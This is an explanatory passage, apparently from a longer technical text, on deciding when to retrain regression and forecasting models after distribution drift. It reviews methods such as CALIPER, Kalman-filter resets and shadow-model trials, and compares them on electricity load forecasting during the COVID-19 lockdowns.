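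For example, four pairs at distances 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 have weights of 0.61, 0.41, 0.33 and 0.22 when $\theta = 1$. The weights add up to 1.57 and their squares add up to 0.69, so the effective sample size is $1.57^2/0.69$, or about 3.5. When $\theta = 16$, the closest pair has almost all the weight, and the effective sample size is 1.003.

CALIPER continues only if the effective sample size at $\theta = 16$ is at least $3(d+1)$. For a single measurement, the minimum is 6. If the distances are spread evenly between zero and twice their mean, the effective sample size is about a sixteenth of the number of pairs, so CALIPER needs about 96 pairs. With more measurements, the minimum rises and close neighbours become rarer.

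For each value of $\theta$, CALIPER then fits a weighted linear regression to the reference pairs, predicts the test reading's successor and adds the error to that value's running total. It triggers retraining when the totals never increase from one value of $\theta$ to the next, meaning that relying more on closer neighbours never makes the predictions worse overall. The idea is that a straight line fitted to the whole window cannot follow a curved relation, but local fits can once they have enough neighbours to average out the noise.

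This reasoning fails if the relation is linear, because the fit to the whole window is then already the right kind of model, and concentrating on close neighbours only adds noise. It also fails if bus trip times vary at random around 36 minutes. An average of 30 trips would be a good model, but CALIPER could wait indefinitely, because the last trip time doesn't help predict the next. CALIPER could also trigger too early by chance, since the first totals contain only one error each. In the paper's overview diagram, the pattern must last for several updates before retraining, but the printed algorithm retrains the first time it occurs.

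### What the theory shows

Ideally, a system would retrain at the smallest sample size that, with high probability, gives an acceptably low error on future data. It can't observe that error in advance, so CALIPER uses state dependence as a substitute. Fujiwara and colleagues define state dependence as the probability that two readings within a distance $r$ of each other are still within $c\,r$ one step later, for a fixed constant $c$.

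Their theorem compares two windows of equal length from the same process, both with enough close neighbours. If one passes the test and the other fails it, each by a clear margin, then with high probability the first has stronger state dependence. The algorithm does not require this margin. The theorem is also hard to interpret, because this probability is mainly a property of the process, which the two windows share. Because the windows are equally long, the theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

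A model retrained when CALIPER triggers is not guaranteed to be accurate. Fujiwara and colleagues cite a bound on the gap between a network's training and test errors, which is proportional to a measure of the network's complexity and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They suggest, as an interpretation, that stronger state dependence tends to reduce this complexity.

### CALIPER against fixed sample sizes

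The tests used data from human motion capture, a simulated chemical plant, five sensors in a car and simulated chaotic systems. The three main model families were kernel ridge regression, a small neural network with 32 hidden units, and a Transformer, a larger network for sequences. After each alarm from ADWIN or KSWIN, the system retrained either when CALIPER triggered or after a fixed number of points (128, 512 or 2,048). The table shows the mean squared error with ADWIN, averaged over predictions 1, 15 and 30 steps ahead. In the last column, the model took small gradient steps as data arrived and never retrained.

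| Data and model | CALIPER | 128 points | 512 points | 2,048 points | Incremental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motion capture, small network | 7.106 | 9.894 | 23.89 | 11.05 | 412.6 |
| Motion capture, Transformer | 10.96 | 17.24 | 20.92 | 12.11 | 22.08 |
| Chemical plant, small network | 1.790 | 2.039 | 1.803 | 2.264 | 3.699 |
| Chemical plant, Transformer | 1.818 | 1.949 | 2.058 | 2.397 | 2.376 |
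| Car, small network | 2.090 | 2.173 | 2.203 | 2.082 | 2.406 |
| Car, Transformer | 2.069 | 2.245 | 2.118 | 2.071 | 1.866 |
| Chaotic systems, small network | 0.432 | 0.595 | 0.452 | 0.506 | 71.75 |
| Chaotic systems, Transformer | 0.549 | 0.726 | 0.474 | 0.540 | 0.582 |

Across all 24 combinations of dataset, model family and detector, CALIPER had a lower error than every fixed size in 12 and tied with the best in 2. It did worse than the best fixed size in the other 10, though never by more than 16%, so Fujiwara and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as consistently matching or exceeding the best fixed size. Always using 128 points would have been up to 66% worse than the best fixed size, and always using 2,048 points up to 49% worse. With 512 points, the error was more than three times as high in one case. CALIPER is useful because it avoids a very bad choice without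 any tuning to the dataset and adds little computation.

How well CALIPER chose when to retrain is less clear. On the chemical plant data, the 2,048-point rule gave the same results with both detectors, to three decimal places, in each of the three model families. One likely reason is that the system never collected enough points to retrain. On the car data with KSWIN, CALIPER's errors nearly match those of the 2,048-point rule, so CALIPER may have retrained rarely or not at all. The comparison also lacks a rule that retrains repeatedly on a growing window, which is the natural alternative for small models.

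### Why incremental updating won in one study and lost in another

On motion capture, the small network's error was 58 times as high with incremental updating as with CALIPER. But every fixed data size also did far better than incremental updating, so most of that gap comes from unstable updates rather than CALIPER's timing. The researchers chose the learning rate using data from before the online phase. A rate that works for small movements can be too high for large ones, because gradient steps grow with the inputs as well as the error. For example, a step that corrects 250% of an error leaves an error on the same input that is 1.5 times as large, in the opposite direction.

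With the Transformer on the car data, incremental updating had a lower error than CALIPER with ADWIN. The paper's main comparison lists the errors as 1.866 and 1.948, but CALIPER's errors at the three horizons in the full results average 2.07, so the real difference is about 10% instead of 4%. With kernel ridge regression on the chemical plant data, incremental updating also had a lower error than CALIPER, at 1.780 against 2.055.

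These results seem to contradict Dasari, who found that the choice of retraining policy made no practical difference once a model updated after every point. The two studies tested very different things:

| | Dasari | Fujiwara and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner | Linear classifier | Kernel regression and neural networks |
| Task | Choose one of two classes | Forecast several measurements up to 30 steps ahead |
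| Update rule | One gradient step per point, logistic loss | Online gradient descent on a prediction error |
| Drift | Artificial changes at known times | Changes in real and simulated systems, flagged by a detector |

Logistic loss limits the effect of any single mistake, and a linear classifier trained with it has no poor local solutions where gradient steps can get stuck. A neural network trained on squared errors has neither safeguard. Dasari also warns that the result may not hold for deep models, and that it is strongest when retraining and updating use the same kind of model and optimiser. On the loan data, scheduled retraining lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.715 to 0.702, which Dasari attributes to starting afresh on a small sample of recent data.

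The update rule can determine the outcome even for linear regression. In *Optimal Training of the Online Newton Algorithm based on Conformal CUSUM*, Grava and Vrins (2026) simulated 2,000 points with five inputs and one abrupt change halfway through. Their method, Lean-ONS, updates a linear model at every point. After an alarm, it estimates when the change happened, refits the model to the data since then and continues updating. The table shows the mean squared error after the change, averaged over 500 runs. Noise contributes 0.25 of the error, and the middle column can be calculated from the other two.

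| Method | First 100 points | Next 900 points | All 1,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online Newton step, no reset | 134.66 | 67.5 | 74.23 |
| Recursive least squares | 66.62 | 1.45 | 7.97 |
| Online gradient descent | 11.78 | 0.35 | 1.49 |
| Passive-aggressive regression | 9.25 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Lean-ONS | 9.67 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Reset at the true time of the change | 3.85 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

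Incremental learning came close to retraining when the update rule was suitable, but the error was about 60 times as high when it wasn't. Passive-aggressive regression, which makes a large correction after every large error, recovered slightly faster than Lean-ONS but remained less accurate afterwards. Grava and Vrins tuned every method on simulated changes of the same kind, so the simple methods would probably do less well on an unexpected change.

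Lean-ONS could retrain on very few points because the change was huge compared with the noise. The best moment for a single retraining would be after about nine points, by the same formula as for the bus model. Lean-ONS also uses points from before the alarm. Its detector gives each error a score, which is above 1 if the error is unusually large, and multiplies successive scores. It estimates that the change began at the point from which the product of scores up to the alarm is largest. For example, if the scores are 0.7, 0.7, 5, 0.7, 5 and 5, the largest product is 87.5, starting from the third score. CALIPER starts its window at the alarm, so it discards the new data that arrived during the detection delay.

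### Ensembles that replace their members on a schedule

Another option is to keep several models and replace them at different times, so that some have trained only on recent data and others on a longer history. *On Ensemble Techniques for Data Stream Regression* (Gomes, Montiel and colleagues) tested this on 17 regression datasets with ensembles of 30 models. A replacement trained in the background, without affecting the predictions, until it took over. This happened after a set number of points, at a random time, or when ADWIN detected a change in the errors of the model it would replace. One version never replaced any models.

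The table shows each version's average rank among the eight tested (lower is better) and its RMSE on two artificial streams that change abruptly every 125,000 points. The training lengths are for the first model, and the others trained for longer.

| Replacement rule | Average rank | RMSE, hyperplane stream | RMSE, cluster stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training on 300 points | 5.12 | 4.68 | 22.6 |
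| After training on 1,000 points | 3.29 | 4.32 | 17.9 |
| After training on 2,500 points | 3.00 | 4.16 | 15.4 |
| When ADWIN detects a change | 4.47 | 4.94 | 14.9 |
| Never | 3.94 | 5.16 | 13.6 |

Replacing models after 300 points of training was clearly too early. The longest schedule had the best average rank, ahead of the version with drift detection. But these averages mostly measure accuracy long after a change, when fast detection matters little. Never replacing a model worked best on the cluster stream, even though that stream changes abruptly.

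Some other results in the same study favour detection. On the artificial data, an adaptive random forest for regression, which runs ADWIN on each tree, had an average rank of 2.4, compared with 3.7 for an ensemble on the long schedule. On the seven real datasets, the ensemble did better, with an average rank of 1.9 compared with 2.9 for the forest. On the hyperplane stream, a single regression tree with built-in change detection had an RMSE of 1.88, far below that of any ensemble. A schedule can therefore match a detect-and-recover method on average, but which works better depends on the data and the type of model.

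### Testing a new model before it replaces the old one

Gomes and colleagues' background models took over whether or not they were better. A safer rule is to run the new model alongside the old one, compare their errors on the same new data points, and switch only if the new one does better. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a version that takes less compute, comparing the deployed model with a small, frequently retrained "shadow learner". A full retraining requires more evidence when deployment is risky and less when prediction errors have serious consequences.

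In *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, Dutta (2026) tested a rule for replacing a deployed model that forecast whether cryptocurrency prices would rise, fall or stay about level. Roughly once every four weeks, the system copied the current model and refitted the copy to the previous 28 days of data. Both versions then predicted the following week and kept updating. The copy replaced the current model only if its average log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the actual outcome, was at least 0.0001 lower.

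Over 48 weeks, only 114 of 528 refitted models passed the one-week trial. The rule lowered the log loss very slightly, by 0.15% compared with replacing the model immediately, 0.08% compared with waiting a week and then always replacing it, and 0.04% compared with updating the old model without ever refitting it. Trials of two or three weeks gave similar results. The one-week trial correctly indicated whether the new model would be better over the next three weeks in 74% of cases.

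The trial was much more valuable when retraining produced worse models, as it did with a different neural network. The refitted models did well on past data but failed on new data. Replacing the model automatically raised the log loss to 12.7, or to 15.9 with a week's wait. Giving all three outcomes equal probability would score 1.10. With the trial in place, 236 of the 240 refitted models failed it and the loss stayed at 1.071, almost the same as without any refitting.

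The transit agency could need only a short trial after the bridge closure. If the new model is nearly perfect and the old one is 6 minutes off, the new model has a 98.7% chance of having the lower squared error over five trips. If the old model is only 1 minute off, reaching even 97.7% takes 144 trips, but waiting also does less harm. Both models have to predict the same trips so that random delays affect them equally. With a 1-minute difference, comparing them on different trips would take about ten times as many trips.

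A short trial gives weaker protection against adopting a worse model after a false alarm. Suppose nothing has changed and the agency has trained a new four-coefficient model on ten trips. A five-trip trial would favour this worse model over an accurate old one in more than one case in five, and a 20-trip trial would do so in about one in twelve. After a real closure, however, each trip before the trial ends adds 6 minutes of error. A five-trip trial therefore adds 30 minutes if the true trip times arrive immediately, but 150 minutes if they arrive 20 trips late.

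The agency can avoid most of this delay by starting the trial while the new model is still learning. If the model predicts each trip before training on it, the same trips can be used for both testing and training, as in alternating learners. The first few predictions will be poor, so the comparison should give more weight to the latest ones. By the tenth trip, the new model's expected squared error is about 16, including noise, compared with 45 for the old one.

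## How did electricity forecasters adapt when demand changed suddenly?

Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, because they can store very little of the electricity their customers use. They use a forecast of the next day's demand, or *load*, to schedule power stations. A load-forecasting model is a regression model that predicts demand for each hour or half-hour. Its main inputs are the calendar, the temperature (which drives heating and cooling) and recent demand, such as the load at the same time a day and a week earlier.

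In March 2020, many governments closed workplaces and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19. Electricity demand fell even though the calendar and the weather looked normal, because people's daily activities, a hidden variable, had changed. Using recent demand as a model input only partly solved the problem. For example, a model might predict Monday's demand as 1.2 times Sunday's because offices and factories normally reopen on Monday. If Sunday's demand is 45 gigawatts (GW), the model predicts 54 GW for Monday. But if demand rises by only 5% during lockdown, the true figure is about 47 GW, and the model overpredicts in the same way every Monday.

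Models that were not updated could fail badly when demand changed. Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, tested forecasts for 13 building complexes in Melbourne. For one complex, a neural network trained on three months of data and then left unchanged had an average error of 11.7 kilowatt-hours before the first lockdown and 87.4 during it, when copying the last hour's load would have given 50.6. The same type of network, updated after every new data point, had errors of 7.9 and 15.7. Updating did not help a linear model, whose error rose from 12.7 to 89.6 with or without updates. The researchers chose its learning rate using a single month well before the lockdown, which may have favoured a rate too low for later updates to make a difference.

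### The French model and the Kalman filter

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, worked at EDF, the main French electricity provider. EDF's leading forecasting tool is a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up separate effects:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_{t,j}) + \text{noise}.$$

Each $f_j$ is a smooth curve, for example of demand against temperature. The researchers fitted one such model for each half-hour of the day to data from 2012 to August 2019. Their models' MAPE was 1.39% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020 and rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown.

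A few weeks of lockdown data are too few to fit all the curves again. One of their approaches therefore froze the curves and adapted only a multiplier for each effect, which left ten numbers to adjust. If $f_t$ is the column of effects at time $t$, including a constant, and $\theta_t$ the column of multipliers, the forecast is $\theta_t^{T}f_t$. A *Kalman filter* updates the multipliers on the assumption that they drift at random, by amounts with covariance $Q$, while the demand itself has noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The matrix $P_t$ records how uncertain the multipliers are. Each new observation $y_t$ leads to four steps:

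1. Calculate the forecast error, $y_t - \theta_t^{T}f_t$.
2. Calculate the gain, $K_t = P_tf_t/(f_t^{T}P_tf_t + \sigma^2)$, which is large when the multipliers are uncertain compared with the noise.
3. Correct the multipliers by the gain times the error.
4. Reduce $P_t$ to reflect what the observation revealed, then add $Q$ to allow for drift: $P_{t+1} = P_t - K_tf_t^{T}P_t + Q$.

The *static* version sets $Q = 0$, which makes it recursive least squares without forgetting. The *dynamic* version uses a constant $Q$ fitted to pre-lockdown data, so each multiplier can adapt at its own speed. The researchers also tried both versions with a reset, which adds a large matrix to $P$ once, on the day the lockdown begins.

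The bus model shows why one reset has such a large effect. Without a reset, the first trip after the closure corrects only 0.1% of the 6-minute error if 1,000 trips came before it. If the noise variance is 9 and the agency adds 36 to $P$ on the day of the closure, the gain rises to $36/(36+9) = 0.8$. Ignoring noise, the first trip then corrects 80% of the error and the second brings the total to 89%. However, if a flat tyre delayed that first trip, 80% of that delay would also enter the estimate.

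The table shows the MAPE in percent for the French data.

| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-series model of past load only (ARIMA) | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM, never updated | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM with ARIMA correction of its errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Least squares with exponential forgetting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
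| Static Kalman filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Static Kalman filter with reset | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Dynamic Kalman filter with reset | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |

The reset accounts for most of the improvement. It cut the static filter's first-month error by 42%, and adding constant drift made almost no further difference. Without a reset, the dynamic filter was only slightly better than ordinary exponential forgetting, because a drift rate fitted to quiet years is too slow for a lockdown.

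Obst and colleagues describe the adapted forecasts as close to pre-pandemic accuracy, which is fair for the second period, but in the first month even the best filter's error was about twice the usual level. An operator's errors would have been somewhat higher in both periods, because the tests used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

### Borrowing from Italy and from Saturdays

France had no earlier lockdown in its records, so a system that searches its memory for similar historical points would have found no close match. Italy, however, had locked down a week earlier. Obst and colleagues fitted a similar additive model to Italian data from 2015 to 2019, then *fine-tuned* it, which means that they started from the existing coefficients and took a limited number of gradient steps (usually 50 to 100) on recent data. Here the recent data began on 28 February 2020. Let $\delta$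 be the resulting change in the Italian coefficients. The French model then used

$$\beta_{\text{France}} + \rho\,\delta,$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of French to Italian consumption over a year. They left out the time-of-year effect, which differs too much between countries.

On the first two days of the French lockdown, this adjustment gave an RMSE of 1,984 megawatts (MW), compared with 3,005 MW for the unadapted GAM and 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a reset. A reset makes a model learn quickly from new data, but little data from the French lockdown was available yet. Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, which made the adjustment borrowed from Italy misleading.

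| Method | 16 March to 15 April (MAPE, %) | 16 April to 7 June (MAPE, %) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italian adjustment only | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Fine-tuning on French data | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Italian adjustment, then French fine-tuning | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted average without the Saturday model | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Weighted average with the Saturday model | 2.54 | 1.49 |

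Starting from Italy helped in the first few days, but over the whole first month it was no better than fine-tuning on French data alone. Transfer can also work within a country. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* reuses Kalman-adapted GAMs from some local French networks to forecast others, and reports good results during the first lockdown.

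Weekday demand during lockdown had come to resemble Saturday demand in shape, so the Saturday model used the closest match in past French demand. Its forecasts were too low, and it performed poorly on its own. But it improved the weighted average, whose weights depend on each model's past accuracy, because the other models' forecasts were too high and the errors offset each other. For example, if one forecast is 4% too high and another is 6% too low, an average that weights them 60% and 40% is exactly right. Some of this gain depends on hindsight, since the researchers added the Saturday model after seeing how lockdown demand behaved. By the second period, the other models had adapted, and the Saturday model made the average slightly worse.

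### The post-COVID competition

The French study replayed past data, but a later competition required live forecasts, although for a period that began ten months after the break. In this competition, described by Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022) in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*, teams received almost four years of hourly data from an undisclosed city with an average load of about 1,100 MW. For each of 30 days, from 18 January to 16 February 2021, they had to predict demand for all 24 hours using data that ended at 8 a.m. the previous day. The rules prohibited outside data, including any about lockdowns.

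Twenty teams finished, but only nine were clearly more accurate than a benchmark that copied the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). On the leaderboard in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, the benchmark had a mean absolute error of 15.5 MW. Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude, two of the researchers behind the French study, won with 10.8 MW, or about 1% of the average load. Hongqiao Peng came second with 11.8 MW and Florian Ziel third with 11.9 MW. In their tests, the organisers found the winning entry better than all the others but could not separate second place from fifth.

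The winners describe their method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021). They trained several models on data from before 2020 and froze the nonlinear parts, as in the French study. In a small neural network, for example, they froze every layer but the last. Kalman filters then used new data to adapt the remaining coefficients, which changed the strength of each effect but not its shape. A further correction, based on the forecast errors of the latest 24 hours, cut the unadapted neural network's error by 57% in the competition period, but by only 3% in early 2020, before demand changed.

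The table gives the mean absolute error in MW during the competition, with that correction included. *VIKING* is a filter that continuously estimates the noise and the speed of drift from the data, so nobody has to set $Q$ or the date of a break.

| Adaptation | GAM | Linear regression | Neural network | Autoregressive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.7 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Static | 17.0 | 15.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
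| Static, reset in March 2020 | 28.4 | 14.4 | 35.4 | 27.9 |
| Dynamic | 15.3 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Dynamic, reset in March 2020 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Dynamic, drift rate set on 2020 data | 12.4 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| VIKING | 12.7 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 14.4 |

The static filter with a reset, which had done well in France, was now the worst choice for three of the four models. Demand had partly returned to its earlier pattern, but the filter still gave equal weight to all the data since its reset. Suppose demand was 100 before the lockdown, dropped to 80 and then climbed steadily to 95 over ten months. The average since the reset is 87.5, which is 7.5 too low. A model that never adapted still predicts 100, which is 5 too high. A static filter without a reset averages three years at 100 with the ten months since, which gives about 97, or 2 too high. The GAM's errors follow this order,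 but the linear regression's don't.

Partial recovery also makes it hard to tell which data are stale. Ziel (2021), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, observed that demand recovered slowly and that in 2021 it was still below earlier years during peak hours. Ziel's entry trained models on windows of 28 to 1,123 days and weighted them by recent accuracy, which avoided having to choose a single window. For the forecast of 1 February, the selection procedure picked five models, including two trained on about three years of data and others trained on three to seven months. On the validation data, the combination's error was about 10% lower than that of the best single model.

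De Vilmarest and Goude also averaged 28 versions of their models, which gave an error of 10.9 MW, slightly below the best single version's 11.2 MW. More importantly, averaging meant they didn't need to know in advance which version would be best. The drift rate that worked best in early 2021 had not been the best on earlier data.

We can't tell from this competition how the methods would have performed in the first week of lockdown, because every team had ten months of data from after the break. Farrokhabadi and colleagues also question whether the methods would work during a different event or in another city.

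### Learning how fast to adapt from an earlier crisis

France had a second shock in the winter of 2022–23, when demand fell about 10% below its historical trend after electricity prices had reached a record high. The method in *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) also multiplies each effect by a factor that changes over time, but it finds the factors by solving a single least-squares problem instead of updating them step by step. A penalty controls how quickly the factors can change. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using data from April and May 2020, during the first lockdown, rather than the quieter months just before the test period.

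The lockdown data were a poor guide to demand in the energy crisis, but they could still be used to estimate how fast a model should adapt after a sudden change. Over the six months from September 2022, the adaptive model had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.5%, compared with 3.0% for the same kind of model without adaptation and 1.8% for VIKING. On the competition data, the method had an error of 9.9 MW, about 9% below the winning entry's, although the correct answers were public by then.

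### When replay hurt

The winning filters stored no old data points for retraining. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) tested whether replaying such points helps. The study used 23 months of measurements, taken every 15 minutes, from 95 parts of a regional grid: 7 generators, 59 consumers and 29 groups of customers without individual meters. Neural networks predicted power from weather forecasts and the calendar, but not from recent demand. They were trained on the first 104 days, updated over about the next 570 days, and tested on the final 31.

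The system, a version of CLeaR, counts a data point as novel if its error exceeds 0.9 or 1.3 times the mean error at the last update. It updates the network once it has collected 3,000 or 5,000 novel points. At four points an hour, collecting 3,000 takes at least 31 days, so a system starting with an empty store would have spent the whole first month of the French lockdown on its old model. Ordinary noise can also exceed the error thresholds. If errors follow a bell curve and the system measures their absolute size, between 30% and 47% of points count as novel even when nothing has changed. The trigger therefore works partly as a schedule, producing updates even without drift and more frequent ones during it. In most versions, the system updated the forecasting network five to seven times on average.

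Three versions replayed real data. One drew it at random from the whole history, one from only the last few update periods, and one from those same periods but favouring the latest. *Generative replay* trained on artificial points from a network that imitates past data. Another version penalised changes to the network weights that had mattered most for earlier data, and stored no old data. The last combined this penalty with some familiar points collected since the previous update. The table shows RMSE as a fraction of each unit's capacity, averaged over the 95 units.

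| Method | Update period, measured afterwards | Final month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never updated | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Random replay | 0.086 | 0.159 |
| Recent replay | 0.080 | 0.161 |
| Recent replay, weighted | 0.083 | 0.158 |
| Generative replay | 0.046 | 0.152 |
| Weight penalty, no replay | 0.116 | 0.140 |
| Weight penalty with familiar points | 0.112 | 0.135 |
| Trained on the full history | 0.037 | 0.142 |

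Replay helped the networks reproduce past data but made them worse at predicting the next month. Random replay's final error was only 4% lower than that of a network that was not updated after the first 104 days. The versions with a weight penalty had errors 15% and 18% lower than that network's, and slightly lower than those from training on the full history. He and colleagues attribute this to drift in the relation between inputs and power, which makes some forgetting useful.

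Replay worked much better for the part of the system that compresses and reconstructs the weather and calendar inputs. In the final month, random replay had an error of 0.053 on this part, compared with 0.180 for the weight penalty alone. A possible reason is that old weather records are still realistic inputs, even though the same weather may now lead to different demand.

The evidence against replay is limited because it comes from one test month and the differences are small compared with the spread of about 0.08 between units. The study did not test plain updating on new data, without replay or a penalty, so we can't separate the harm done by replay from the benefit of the penalty. The researchers also chose each version's settings by how well it fitted the update period, which favors settings that help it remember that period over settings that help it predict later data. The near-tie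 between random and recent replay means little, because "recent" covered the last three, five or seven updates out of only about seven.

### Using what people already know

People in France knew about the lockdown before its effects appeared in the forecasting models, so the Kalman reset used a date entered by hand and needed no drift detector. In a simulation, a learner can detect a change only from its errors. A transit agency that receives notice of a bridge closure could also reset its model on a known date, although the date doesn't indicate how large the change will be or how long it will last.

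Forecasters can also measure the hidden variable. In Melbourne, Prabowo and colleagues added readings from 42 automatic pedestrian counters to the inputs. With the best forecasting network, this improved forecasts for 5 of the 13 building complexes, mostly by between 3% and 23%. The researchers warn that so many extra inputs can lead to overfitting. *ElecLoad* (2026) takes a broader approach, using an AI agent to analyse how the effects of several events change over time and guide the load forecast accordingly.

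Human judgement can also make forecasts worse. During the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing how they combined their models. On one day they relied on a single model because it had been by far the best over the previous week. They later calculated that keeping their first combination would have given an error of 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. They based these changes on a few days or weeks of errors, unlike the French reset, which was based on a publicly announced date.
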